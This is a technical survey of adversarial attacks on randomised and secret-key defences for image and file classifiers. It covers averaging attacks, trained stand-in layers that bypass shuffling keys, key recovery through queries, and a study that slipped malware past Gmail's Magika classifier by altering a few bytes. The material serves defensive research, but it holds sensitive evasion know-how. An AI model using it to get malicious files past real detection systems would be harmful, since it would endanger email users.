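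An attacker who doesn't know the next draw can average over many, as attackers do with random resizing to improve transfer. At each step, the attacker draws $m$ new transformations $t_1,\dots,t_m$ from the defence's own distribution and follows the average gradient

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_x L\big(\theta,t_j(x+\delta),y\big)$$

This method is called expectation over transformation, or EOT. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used it against both defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Against random resizing and padding, noise of about 8 levels reduced accuracy to 0.0%, from 32.8% in the designers' strongest test. The attack was targeted and succeeded on every image, even when success required the network to be wrong ten times out of ten.

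Attacking the defences of Guo and colleagues required an extra step, because quilting and total variance minimisation have no usable gradient. Athalye and colleagues applied the transformation normally to compute the network's output, but computed the gradient as if the transformation changed nothing. This works because the rebuilt image looks much like the original. Accuracy fell to 0% at the smallest noise limit that Guo and colleagues had considered. After corresponding with them, Athalye and colleagues noted that the defence might be stronger against an attacker who didn't know exactly how the quilting worked. That would be a reason to keep those details secret, but they didn't test it.

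Xie and colleagues had considered attacking all 12,528 patterns at once but dismissed this as computationally impossible. They attacked 21 instead, using the same 21 at every step. Athalye and colleagues concluded that the resulting noise had overfitted those patterns. The designers had therefore tested their defence against overfitted noise, and overfitting was the very weakness the defence was meant to exploit. EOT avoids this by drawing new patterns at every step, much as a model can't memorise training examples if it never sees the same one twice.

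The number of draws per step mattered little for these defences. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, repeated the attacks with a single new draw at each step. Against resizing and padding, an attack of 200 steps succeeded 100% of the time, whereas EOT had used 30,000 gradients per image. Against the defence of Guo and colleagues, 1,000 steps succeeded 99.0% of the time. Because the adversarial noise builds up over many steps, the attack still averages over many draws.

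### The better the network copes, the less the randomness protects

A designer can respond by adding more randomness. This also makes the network less accurate, so the designer must train it on transformed images. Gao and colleagues show that this training removes the protection. They call a network invariant if it gives an image the same label under every random transformation. If a network is perfectly invariant, the transformation never changes the label, so noise that fools the undefended network also fools the defended one.

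They prove that the trade-off exists in a simple case where each input is one number. It comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the classifier goes by the sign. The defence adds a random number with a mean of 1 to every input. Retraining then moves the classifier's threshold from 0 to 1, and a majority vote over many draws removes the remaining randomness. If the attacker can shift an input by 0.5 and the random number has a standard deviation of 1, their formulas give these results:

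| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Share of correct answers that survive the attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random number added | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| The same, retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Retrained, with majority vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the middle column, where the defence seems to help until the network adapts to it. In the last column, it never helps. The random number causes errors of its own, many on inputs whose classification the attacker would have changed anyway.

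They found the same trade-off in real networks with BaRT, a 2019 defence that applies several randomly chosen transformations in a row. Training on transformed images raised accuracy above 90% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, but also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%.

A keyed network avoids this trade-off. It trains on only one transformation, so it can be accurate under its own key without being invariant to other transformations. This may be the best argument for fixing the transformation. However, the network can still learn to undo its own key, as the first layer of a vision transformer can.

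### How much the averaging attack can miss

EOT can itself be a weak test. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) first retested BaRT with noise of up to 16 levels. BaRT's designers had taken gradients from small networks trained to imitate its transformations. An attack using those gradients left the defended network at 52.3% accuracy, but using exact gradients wherever they existed cut accuracy to 25.2%. The imitations were poor. For example, each output pixel depended only on input pixels a short distance away, so the small networks couldn't reproduce a crop, which moves pixels much further.

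Sitawarin and colleagues then built the strongest defence of this type that they could, using 33 transformations and an automated search for the best settings. They attacked it on the ten-class subset of ImageNet:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 89.0% |
| AutoAttack, averaging ten draws | 85.5% |
| Ordinary EOT | 70.8% |
| Their improved attack | 6.3% |

The improved attack averages the network's raw scores before computing the loss, gives more weight to gradients that pass through skip connections, and combines several momentum terms. The new momentum rule alone left accuracy at 23%, and the other two changes without momentum left it at 51%. Sitawarin and colleagues treat a random defence as an infinite family of networks that share their weights, so noise made on some members has to transfer to the others. The skip-connection weighting came from research on transfer, but three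 other methods from that research made their attack worse.

On CIFAR-10 the attack improved much less, lowering accuracy from 33.8% under ordinary EOT to 29.9%. The defense kept some robustness, but an ordinary network with adversarial training kept 45.3% accuracy under attack and had about the same clean accuracy.

The AutoAttack figure also matters for the keyed defences. Sitawarin and colleagues attribute AutoAttack's weakness partly to the fact that its attacks usually stop as soon as the network makes one mistake, which may depend on a lucky random draw. There is no reason to expect noise made this way on a network with one key to be strong enough to fool a network with another. The designers of the per-device scheme for ImageNet relied on AutoAttack, so the small losses they found may be due more to the weakness of the attack than to the keys.

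### Newer defences, 2025 to 2026

Designers of recent defenses mostly test against EOT. Some now try to make its averaging fail by training the network so that its gradients under different random draws point in unrelated directions.

*DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) places four small trained filters in front of a frozen ImageNet network and uses them at random. Training penalises any alignment between the filters' gradients. Under EOT with 40 steps of PGD and a limit of 4 levels, accuracy was 48% to 57% on four networks, compared with 5% to 11% for BaRT. The penalty seems to be responsible, because removing it cut accuracy on one network from 53.8% to 3.7%. But the paper's theorem bounds how well noise made on a single filter transfers, whereas an attacker who knows the defence can attack all four together. Forty steps is also few, since the attack by Sitawarin and colleagues needed more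 than a thousand before its results levelled off.

*DIGN* (Ye, Wang and Zhou, 2026) adds random noise to each image, trains small extra components inside a hardened network to cope with it, and then smooths the noisy image 50 times with an edge-preserving filter. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 82.3% on clean images and 76.1% under the gradient attacks in AutoAttack, where the hardened network alone scored 47.0%. Raising the number of draws per step from 5 to 30 reduced accuracy from 74.9% to 68.7% without the smoothing, but only from 80.5% to 79.7% with it.

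Their measurements suggest that 30 draws may be far too few. The average cosine between two gradients in the unsmoothed network was only 0.00095. If the gradients are about equally long, the part specific to each draw is about 32 times as long as the shared part $s$. Averaging 30 draws would achieve about 17% of the greatest possible effect, and reaching 71% would take roughly 1,000 draws. A weak shared part helps the defender, but it also makes it hard to tell a strong defence from a weak attack. The test that varied the draws used 20 steps, so it computed at most 600 gradients per image.

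*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) combines predictions from randomly altered views of each image to protect models that keep adjusting to new data. When the attacker averaged over eight views, the defence kept only a small advantage over the unprotected model, far smaller than its advantage against noise transferred from another network. *MOAT* (2026) uses random resizing to stop noise that makes vision transformers waste computation. It argues that averaging over random transformations (EOT) would take the attacker much more time. Athalye and colleagues had already rejected this kind of argument, saying that a defence doesn't become more robust when an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

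In *Faults That Fortify*, Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026) use randomness only during training. They run the graphics processor at a reduced voltage, which causes small arithmetic errors, and then use the finished network at normal voltage. The network resists noise somewhat better. They tested it with plain PGD and no averaging, which is appropriate because the finished network has no randomness to average over.

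### What carries over to a fixed secret

Until the attacker sees a device's answers, the device's unknown key is like a single random draw. If some noise works under most keys, the attacker should be able to find it by averaging over enough of them. The size of the key space does not prevent this, just as having 12,528 patterns did not. But sampling keys is harder than sampling paddings. In the scheme of Xie and colleagues, one set of weights works with every pattern, so anyone who has the weights can compute a correct gradient for any draw. A stolen keyed network works properly only with its own key, so the attacker may have to train other networks to get correct gradients for other keys.

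Fixing the transformation removes one weakness of random defences. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who submits the same altered image repeatedly. If a random defence labels the image correctly with probability $p$ each time, it labels it correctly all $N$ times with probability $p^N$. At $p=0.95$, it has only about an 8% chance of withstanding 50 attempts. A device with a fixed transformation gives the same answer every time, so repetition doesn't help the attacker. This advantage disappears across many devices, because noise that works under 5% of keys will fool about five of every hundred differently keyed cars that pass an altered road sign.

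Lucas and colleagues also fixed the random draws in three existing defences and attacked them again. Two were about as robust as before, though one had to combine at least five noisy copies of each image. The third, which cleans images with a diffusion model, fell from 88% accuracy to 67% with one fixed noise pattern, but returned to 88% when it cycled through three. The attacks ran on the fixed versions themselves, so these experiments don't measure how much it would help to hide the seed from the attacker, which Lucas and colleagues leave open.

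A fixed key's main disadvantage is that the attacker's knowledge accumulates. Every answer from the device comes from the same function, so an attacker can keep each small change that helps and build on it. With fresh randomness, a change may seem to help only because of a lucky draw. Gao and colleagues accept that this randomness hinders an attacker with few queries. An attacker with many can average the answers, although halving the error takes four times as many queries.

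*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) tested such an attack by adding averaging to Square, the query attack in AutoAttack. The attack succeeded almost 80% of the time against one earlier random defence and about 70% of the time against two others. It succeeded less often against the paper's own defence, which randomly rescales the network's raw scores.

A manufacturer could combine a fixed secret with fresh randomness, as Iijima and colleagues did with four keyed transformers. Their system resisted AutoAttack far better when it averaged the outputs of three or four randomly chosen transformers than when it always averaged all four. The keys were equally secret in both versions, so the improvement came from the fresh randomness. But there are only five ways to choose three or four transformers from four, and an attacker could average out most of that randomness by repeating each query a few dozen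 times.

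## Whether an attacker with the weights but not the key can succeed

The argument for a secret transformation has four premises:

1. The key stays secret even if the weights do not.
2. The weights do not reveal the key, or anything that would serve in its place.
3. Noise made without the key does not fool the device.
4. The device's answers do not make up for the missing key.

The defence works only if all four conditions hold. Designers of keyed schemes have mostly assumed two of them, that the key stays hidden and that the attacker sees no answers from the device, and have tested the other two.

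### Keeping the key when the weights have leaked

*Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* describes a self-driving car that stores the key and applies it to every camera image, and an online vision service that could ask each user to send the key with the image. The key is harder to protect in the car, which needs it in memory to shuffle an image. Someone who can copy the weights from that memory can usually copy the key too. An attacker might realistically have only the weights if the weights leaked from somewhere else, such as a server, or if the device keeps the key in better protected hardware.

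In *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments* (2023), Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber studied how much of a model such hardware could hide. TrustZone, the secure enclave in many Arm processors, may have only about 30 MB of memory, while a large vision transformer can need more than 500 MB. Their method, PELTA, therefore hides only the first layers. In the transformer ViT-L/16, these layers make up 1.34% of the model and take about 15 MB. The attacker can read all the later layers but can't backpropagate the gradient to the pixels.

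PELTA has no key, and every device runs the same model, but its hidden layers are where a keyed transformation would be. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that each model classifies correctly without an attack. The noise limit is about 8 levels, and APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

| Model | PGD, nothing hidden | PGD, first layers hidden | APGD, nothing hidden | APGD, first layers hidden |
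|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 1.2% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 90.6% |
| ResNet-56 | 0.0% | 81.3% | 0.0% | 57.1% |
| BiT-M-R101x3 | 0.0% | 74.1% | 0.0% | 57.3% |

The attacker in these tests crudely approximated the missing gradient by using a randomly initialised filter to enlarge the gradient from the first readable layer to the size of the image. Queyrut and colleagues note that a better attacker would train a replacement for the hidden layers, but they expect this to require too many resources and did not try it. They also leave out side channels, such as timing or power use, through which an enclave can leak secrets. They add that PELTA does not protect against attacks that need only the model's outputs.

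A shuffling key for 4-by-4 blocks is only a list of 48 positions, so an enclave can easily hold it. But if only the shuffle runs inside the enclave, the shuffled image must leave it to reach the network. An attacker who controls the device can then feed the enclave one image in which all 48 values of a block differ, and read the whole key from the shuffled output.

Moving the first layer into the enclave as well doesn't solve this if the attacker knows that layer's weights and can read its output. Changing one input value changes the output in proportion to the weights at that value's shuffled position. If no two positions have the same weights, 48 such changes reveal the key. The enclave must therefore hide enough layers that the attacker can't work backwards from the first readable values.

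An attacker who extracts the key from one device compromises every device that shares it. A keyed network works properly only with the key it was trained for, so a manufacturer that ships one model file to every device must give them all the same key. If each device has its own key and weights, opening one gives the attacker only a source model for transfer attacks on the rest.

MaungMaung and colleagues designed their per-device scheme for ImageNet against an attacker who knows the architecture, the training data and the public network from which each device's model comes, but does not have the victim's fine-tuned weights. The high accuracies they report under attack therefore don't apply to an attacker who has stolen those weights.

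### What the weights reveal

Anyone with the weights can check a guessed key without access to the device. They transform labelled photographs with the guessed key, run the stolen network on the results, and measure its accuracy. For the LINAC defence, Rusu and colleagues found that accuracy was over 93% with the right key but averaged about 30% across 100,000 random keys.

If a guess at the shuffle puts 46 of the 48 values in the right places, the network receives almost the image it expects and should classify most photographs correctly. An attacker can therefore start with a poor guess and improve it step by step. This would not work against a good cipher, where changing one bit of the key scrambles the whole message.

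LINAC doesn't have this weakness, because its key is the seed of a random number generator, and neighbouring seeds produce unrelated results. Trying all $2^{64}$ seeds at a million per second would take more than 500,000 years.

AprilPyone and Kiya tested two ways of searching for the key to their block-wise scheme. One tried up to 20,000 random keys and stopped at the first that made the network label a single image correctly. With ten classes, wrong keys will often pass this test by luck. Noise made with the resulting key succeeded 3.80% of the time against 4-by-4 shuffling. The other method judged keys on a batch of images, and its noise succeeded 4.45% of the time.

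The other search, which repeatedly swaps two positions, worked well against bit flipping but not against shuffling. It made up to ten passes over all 1,128 pairs of positions and judged each swap by the network's accuracy on 128 images. That accuracy can change only in steps of about 0.8 percentage points. While most of the key is still wrong, a correct swap may not change the measured accuracy, so the search could fail even if the weights contain enough information to find the key.

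#### Training a stand-in for the secret step

Rusu and colleagues found a better method, which they call parametric bypass approximation. The attacker doesn't look for the key at all. They put a small trainable layer $h_\psi$ where the secret transformation should be, keep the stolen weights $\theta$ fixed, and train only the new layer's parameters $\psi$ on ordinary labelled images:

$$\psi^*=\arg\min_{\psi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,L\big(\theta,\,h_\psi(x),\,y\big)$$

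The result is a complete classifier, $f(h_{\psi^*}(x);\theta)$, that takes normal images and has usable gradients throughout. The attacker runs PGD on it and tries the noise on the real device. They never need to apply the secret transformation or see its output.

The stand-in for 4-by-4 shuffling was a single linear layer that acted on each block and initially left it unchanged. Shuffling a block's 48 values is a linear operation, so this layer can reproduce any key exactly. It has only 2,304 weights, and each training step adjusts all of them at once, so the attacker never has to search through the $10^{61}$ possible orderings.

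For LINAC, the stand-in was a convolutional layer with 3-by-3 filters that turned the three colour channels into the 256 channels the classifier takes as input. After 100 passes through the training images, the classifier with this stand-in classified 95.35% of clean test images correctly, compared with 93.08% for the real device. PGD fooled the classifier with the stand-in on every image.

The table gives the real keyed classifiers' accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with noise of up to 8 levels that was made using the stand-ins. Rusu and colleagues trained both classifiers themselves, and the shuffled one was about 97% accurate on images without noise.

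| Attack on the stand-in | LINAC | 4-by-4 shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 68.3% | 0.2% |
| PGD | 44.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD aimed at several wrong classes in turn | 46.8% | 0.0% |
| Square | 48.6% | 0.0% |
| Correct under all four | 35.3% | 0.0% |

An attacker with the weights and the algorithm, but not the key, therefore completely broke the shuffling scheme. The attack needed only a layer that served the same purpose as the secret ordering, and Rusu and colleagues did not report whether theirs had recovered the ordering itself. The claim that the key cannot be extracted from the model may therefore still be true in a narrow sense.

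LINAC held up better because a single convolutional layer can't copy it. LINAC trains a new small network on every image, whereas the stand-in only has to produce something that the classifier labels correctly. When Rusu and colleagues plotted the decision boundaries around five test images, the stand-in's boundaries were much smoother than the real ones, and were sometimes nearer to the image and sometimes further away. So a stand-in with high clean accuracy can give the same labels as the device for almost all ordinary photographs, but different labels when those photographs are slightly changed.

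LINAC's protection also depends on discarding some of the image. When Rusu and colleagues had it encode each image more thoroughly and pass on the reconstructed colours, clean accuracy rose to 96.91% and the protection disappeared.

LINAC's remaining 35.3% accuracy is still unimpressive. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 45.8% against twenty steps of PGD with the same noise limit and nothing hidden from the attacker, although its clean accuracy was about six points lower than LINAC's. A more elaborate stand-in might also reduce LINAC's accuracy further.

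The same attack should work on PELTA, where the attacker also has everything except the first steps. Queyrut and colleagues suggest that training a replacement would take resources comparable to those used to train the original model, at least when much of the model is hidden. But for LINAC, training the replacement took a tenth as many passes through the data as training the classifier, because the attacker could reuse all the stolen weights. The per-device ImageNet scheme uses the same kind of shuffle as the scheme that fell to 0%, so the obvious way to test it is with a linear stand-in, if the attacker has the victim's weights.

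### Noise made without the key

An attacker may not need the weights either. Rusu and colleagues also attacked 4-by-4 shuffling with noise from unrelated networks. Noise from an ordinary network cut accuracy from about 97% to 60.7%, and noise from a network hardened against changes of limited overall length cut it to 21.2%. AprilPyone and Kiya had earlier used noise from a substitute model trained with a key of their own, which succeeded only 5.07% of the time. Their scheme looked strong largely because that substitute was a poor choice of source model.

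Tests with transferred noise can also make a scheme look safer than it is. When Rusu and colleagues limited the overall length of the noise instead of the change to each pixel, noise from the best of these unrelated sources left the shuffled classifier with 69.0% accuracy, while noise made with the stand-in reduced it to 0%. An evaluator who had tested only the unrelated sources might have credited the key with most of that 69%.

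In their other adaptive attacks, the designers used the stolen weights with guessed keys. In one, the attacker transforms the image with an estimated key, adds noise to the transformed version, and then reverses the transformation. This succeeded 3.87% of the time against shuffling and 78.22% against bit flipping, almost the same as using the estimated key to make noise in the usual way. So the quality of the estimate mattered much more than when the attacker added the noise.

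Averaging gradients over 30 guessed keys also failed. This attack succeeded at most about 5% of the time against any of the three block-wise schemes, presumably because a network given the wrong key produces no useful gradients.

#### Unknown preprocessing in face recognition

Averaging works better when the same weights can handle all the candidate transformations. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) studied such a case in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*. A face recogniser uses a detector to crop the face, resizes the crop, and passes it to a network that turns it into a list of features. The attacker had the exact network, ArcFace, but didn't know which detector or resizing method came before it.

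In one experiment, researchers altered 3,000 photographs of 300 people so that a system would no longer match them to other photographs of the same person. When the attacker and the system used the same detector, three attacks succeeded almost every time. With a different detector, the success rate fell to as low as 22%. The resizing method usually made little difference.

To make the noise less dependent on one detector, the attack averaged the loss at each step over nine versions of the image, five with crops from different detectors and four with different resizing. The table gives results for noise made with the MTCNN detector.

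| Attack | Success when the system also uses MTCNN | Success when it uses OpenCV's detector | The same, after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| LowKey | 100% | 66% | 90% |
| MIM | 100% | 69% | 89% |
| TIP-IM | 99% | 84% | 90% |

The original noise had evidently overfitted to its crop. Even with the right detector, the noise could slightly move the detected face, which made the LowKey attack noticeably weaker. Averaging reduced LowKey's effect on the features when the system used MTCNN, but increased it with all the other detectors. Randomly resizing images had produced the same trade-off in the transfer experiments.

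This is good evidence that keeping ordinary preprocessing secret gives little protection, but it doesn't carry over directly to a shuffling key. There were only seven detectors, so the attacker's sample could include the one the system used. The network also worked with all seven, whereas a keyed network works properly only with its own key.

#### A weakness in the tests of newer schemes

AutoAttack was weaker than plain PGD in the transfer tests on LINAC and shuffling, which matters for judging the ImageNet schemes because their designers relied on AutoAttack. With the hardened network as the source, AutoAttack left the shuffled CIFAR-10 classifier at 73.9% accuracy, while plain PGD left it at 31.2%. For LINAC, the figures were 70.3% and 44.1%. AutoAttack was also by far the weakest of the four attacks when Rusu and colleagues made noise with LINAC's stand-in.

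This is direct evidence that AutoAttack's noise transfers poorly, so the per-device scheme's accuracies of around 80% are probably overestimates, even against an attacker without the victim's weights.

In their work on secret patch embeddings, MaungMaung and colleagues also report a weak result for the older block-wise defence. A ResNet-50 with that defence classified 75.69% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, but its accuracy fell to 10.06% in the test where the attacker guesses a key. They ran this test under the older scheme's own threat model, so the attacker presumably had the weights.

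### Using the device's answers

A device applies the right key to every image it receives, so someone who can submit images and see the answers is querying the transformation and the model together. A query attack doesn't require knowing what happens inside, so the key should not hinder it.

The clearest evidence is that the Square attack cut the accuracy of Iijima and colleagues' four keyed transformers to 1.5% with all the correct keys in place.

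AprilPyone and Kiya reported much better results for block-wise shuffling. Three query attacks succeeded 0.2% to 5.0% of the time against 4-by-4 shuffling, compared with 79.9% to 100% against an unprotected network. But they shuffled the attacker's queries with the attacker's own key. This could happen with the online service, where users supply the key, but not with a car that applies the right key itself. Even with the online service, honest users need the right key to get useful answers, so the attacker could sign up as a customer or get the key from one.

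Rusu and colleagues also assume that the attacker never sees LINAC's output under the right key. The 35.3% figure is therefore not an estimate of LINAC's accuracy against an attacker who can query the device.

The stand-in for LINAC failed on many images because its decision boundaries were in the wrong places. An attacker who has the weights and can also see the device's answers could find these errors by submitting slightly altered images, then retrain the stand-in to match the answers. Papernot and colleagues trained their substitute models in much the same way, but they had to learn the whole classifier from the answers, whereas this attacker would only have to learn the first step.

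The attacker could also use the answers to find the key itself. With ten classes, one label carries at most 3.3 bits of information. A 4-by-4 shuffling key contains about 203 bits, so 62 perfectly chosen queries could in principle identify it. A real attack would need more queries and an efficient way to compute the key from the answers, but the size of the key alone does not make the number of queries impractical.

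#### KIDS, an earlier keyed detector

Security researchers had already seen a keyed classifier fail in this way. KIDS, introduced in 2010, detects attacks on computer networks by looking for unusual traffic. Its key is a secret set of separator characters. It splits each message into words at these characters and compares the words with those in normal traffic. The designers expected that an attacker who didn't know the separators could not predict how KIDS would split a message, and so could not disguise an attack as normal traffic.

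*Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System* (Tapiador, Orfila and colleagues, 2015) showed that an attacker who can send messages to KIDS and observe its response can recover the key with few queries. This holds whether the attacker sees the anomaly score or only whether KIDS classes a message as normal.

The number of possible keys again overstated how hard the key was to find. A byte has 256 possible values, so there are $2^{256}$ possible sets of separators, but an attacker can test whether each value is a separator without guessing the whole set at once. If a message contains two familiar words joined by a particular character, KIDS rates it as more normal when that character is a separator. Bit flipping is similar in that each position has only two settings, which may be why the designers' search did so well against it.

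Query attacks matter most when the attacker can query the model they want to fool. Anyone can query a spam filter, an online service or a camera at a door. A car owner usually can't query a stranger's car, and querying their own reveals only what fools a model with a different key.

### What the theory proves

Cryptography works because some problems take too long to solve, even though a solution exists. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) proved in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* that, for at least some tasks, adversarial noise can likewise exist but take too long to find.

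The construction starts with any classification task that has an accurate but vulnerable classifier. Each input gets a new pair of keys, one secret and one public. The public key is attached to the input, along with a digital signature, a short code that only the holder of the secret key can produce but anyone can check with the public key. The new classifier checks the signature first. It rejects the input if the check fails and otherwise gives the old classifier's answer.

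An attacker who alters the input needs a valid signature for the altered version, and can't forge one in any feasible time. They could try to substitute their own public key, but an error-correcting code spreads the key over so many symbols that replacing it would take more changes than the attacker is allowed. An attacker with unlimited time could try every possible signature until one worked, so adversarial inputs still exist, but a realistic attacker can't find them.

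The proof assumes that secure, suitably short signatures exist, and that the noise is limited by how many symbols of the input it changes. It also allows the classifier to give no answer. Garg and colleagues give a second construction, with two labels, where the classifier must always answer. Conversely, they prove that this kind of defence, where noise exists but attackers with limited computing power can't find it, is possible only if some problems are hard to solve in typical cases.

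MaungMaung and colleagues cite this theorem in support of keyed defences, but it supports only the general idea. The proof shows that anyone who fools the classifier could also forge signatures. No such argument exists for shuffled images, and the attack with a linear stand-in fooled the network without solving any hard problem. The classifier of Garg and colleagues also differs in needing only public keys, so the device holds no secret to steal.

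Photographs also don't come with signatures. A camera could sign each picture it takes, which would stop someone from altering the file later. But if an attacker puts stickers on a road sign, the camera will sign a genuine photograph of the altered sign. Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational hardness can protect practical tasks such as image classification.

#### Watermarks, defences and transferable attacks

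Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, proved that every learnable classification task has at least one of the following:

- a watermark, which is a set of hidden test inputs that the owner of a model can use to recognise copies, and that someone who has copied the model can neither detect nor answer correctly;
- a defence, which trains an accurate classifier and raises an alarm if a batch of inputs makes it err much more often than usual;
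- a transferable attack, which produces inputs that cause errors in every model a defender could train within certain limits on computation, and that the defender can't tell from ordinary data.

The proof treats the owner of a watermarked model and someone trying to remove the watermark as players in a game, each with limited computing power. Their best strategies yield a watermark, an adversarial defence or a transferable attack. The theorem guarantees a watermark or a defence only against an opponent with roughly the square root of its owner's computing power. As a rule of thumb, Głuch and colleagues suggest that a defender should use about $T^2$ computation against an attacker limited to $T$.

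A transferable attack in this sense would defeat keyed devices, because it would fool any model the manufacturer could train within the limits, whatever the key. Głuch and colleagues constructed a task for which such an attack exists. The task is to decide which side of an unknown line a point on a circle is on. Half of the points are encrypted so that a defender can compute an answer without seeing the point.

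Suppose the attacker learns the line with an error of about 1%, then chooses points very close to their estimate of it and encrypts them. A defender with somewhat more resources might be wrong on only 0.1% of ordinary points, but all of those errors lie near the line. About one in ten of the attacker's encrypted points would fall where the defender is wrong. Since only half of the attacker's inputs are encrypted, the defender's total error would be about 5%, fifty times the usual rate. The defender can't tell that the points are close to the line, because encryption makes them look like all the others.

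None of this proves that a keyed image classifier is secure. The theorem doesn't establish which of the three possibilities holds for photographs. In its defence, the attacker has the model and there is no secret key. The defence can also count as successful if it only raises an alarm, whereas a car has to act on each road sign. The theorem's attacks don't have to be small changes to a given image, unlike the noise that keyed schemes are meant to stop. The example with the encrypted points isn't quite covered by the theorem, since each encrypted input has many correct answers.

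### How designers have responded

MaungMaung and colleagues accept that adaptive attacks can bypass the original block-wise defence. One response has been to make the secret transformation more complicated, as in the variant that uses a cipher-based lookup table and adds a password to the key. A linear stand-in couldn't copy this transformation, but the table has only 256 entries, so a small network that acts separately on each value could probably learn it. The results for LINAC suggest that security depends on how hard the transformation is to imitate, and that adding more keys of the same kind doesn't make it harder.

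A defender can also choose at random among several keys, as one version of the secret patch embeddings does. Attacks on that version had low reported success rates, but the attacker had none of the secret layers. An attacker with the complete weights could train a stand-in for each key and average over all of them, which would probably succeed much more often.

Hiding those layers makes the attacker's task harder, but it changes the original claim, which was that a small key would protect a model whose weights had leaked. If the defence also needs secret weights, the manufacturer must protect those too, as PELTA does with an enclave.

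Designers can also change the key by retraining the model, as AprilPyone and Kiya note, and the version with secret patch embeddings needs only one pass through ImageNet for each new key. This helps after a single leak, because a stand-in trained for the old weights won't fit the new ones, but it helps less if the attacker can copy the weights again. In cryptography, making a new key takes almost no computation, and breaking it takes far more than anyone has. For 4-by-4 shuffling on CIFAR-10, however, AprilPyone and Kiya trained each keyed network for 200 passes through the data, and Rusu and colleagues trained the stand-in that broke the scheme for only 300.

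## A deployed test: the file-type classifier in Gmail

In 2025, Google started using a keyed transformation in Gmail after its own researchers had shown how to get malware past one of the service's checks. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and eight colleagues, describes both the attack and the defence. The results count against doubts about keyed defences, because the adversarial noise still failed about 80% of the time even though the attacker knew the algorithm and had trained 512 networks with other keys.

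Running every malware scanner on every attachment would take too much computation. Gmail therefore checks quickly for known malware, identifies the file type, and sends the file to a scanner for that type, such as PDF or JavaScript. Magika, a small neural network that Google released to the public in 2024, is one of the tools that identify the type. It reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, 512 each from the start, middle and end. *Magika* (2024), the paper that introduced the tool, estimates that the tool sends several million files a day to Microsoft Office scanners that would otherwise not have scanned them.

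If Magika gets a file's type wrong, malware may go to a scanner that wasn't designed to recognise it. So an attacker only has to fool Magika, which is much easier than fooling the right scanner. At the time, Gmail used the same weights as the public version, so anyone could download them and compute gradients.

Each byte in a file is a whole number from 0 to 255. Neighbouring numbers can mean unrelated things, so unlike in an image, a small change in value is not necessarily a small change in meaning. Nasr and colleagues therefore limited how many bytes the attack could change, and used gradients to choose which ones. They tested it on 1,130 files, ten from each of the 113 types that Magika then recognised.

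An attacker with full access to the weights could make Magika misidentify about 90% of the files by changing five bytes. This test ignored whether the altered files still worked. When the attack had to keep files valid in seven common formats, it needed 13 bytes to reach 90%. With Gmail's permission, the team also sent a malicious PDF to a second account of their own. The file also had to get past other checks, so fooling Magika would not always be enough.

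The number of changed bytes is only a rough measure of the attacker's effort. Too much noise makes a photograph look wrong to a person, but malware doesn't need to look right to anyone, and it still works after a thousand harmless changes. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this and use the count mainly to compare defences.

### A new seed or a new architecture

All the defences Nasr and colleagues tried leave the public model available and use a different, private model in Gmail. The attacker knows the architecture and the training method, including the defence's algorithm, and can collect similar files to train substitute models. Nasr and colleagues collected 20 million files for this purpose. The attacker does not have the private model's weights or any secret values used in training it.

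The simplest private model is a copy retrained with a new random seed. Nasr and colleagues report that, with ten changed bytes, the attack's success rate fell from 90% to 35% when the attacker used one substitute model. The real drop may be larger, because changing five bytes was already enough for 90% success in the earlier test.

Even 35% is far more than the 0% transfer rate that Abdullah, Warren and colleagues found between retrained copies of DeepSpeech. The difference fits their later finding that noise transfers much more easily when a network outputs one label instead of a sequence.

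The attacker then trained more copies and searched for changes that fooled all of them. With enough copies, the transferred attack was almost as effective as a direct attack on the private model, and it needed to change fewer bytes than an attack based on a single copy. So much of the protection from a new seed came from the noise overfitting a single copy, which an attacker can fix by training more copies.

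Changing the private model's architecture reduced transfer further when the attacker had only one substitute. The attacker then trained substitutes with one to four convolutional layers, various filter sizes and one to four fully connected layers, and kept only those with at least 95% accuracy. Attacking these models together improved transfer again. Nasr and colleagues add that this still can't guarantee success against a defender with a lot of computing power.

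### Secret byte offsets

The next defence keeps secret which bytes the model reads. The private model still reads 1,536 bytes from three parts of the file, but the starting point and length of each part differ from the public version. These values work like a key, since the attacker knows the rule for selecting bytes but not the values it uses.

Noise from a single substitute transferred much less than before. The attacker then drew offsets at random, shifting each part by up to a few hundred bytes either way, and trained a separate substitute for each draw. With ensembles of up to 4,096 substitutes, the success rate rose above 90%.

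If each of the three starting points had 400 possible values, 4,096 substitutes would cover less than 0.01% of the 64 million combinations. The attacker didn't need to try them all, because different offsets often select many of the same bytes. A 512-byte window that can move by up to 200 bytes in either direction always contains the same 112 bytes in the middle. The substitutes therefore have much in common with the private model, and noise that works on most of them is likely to work on it too.

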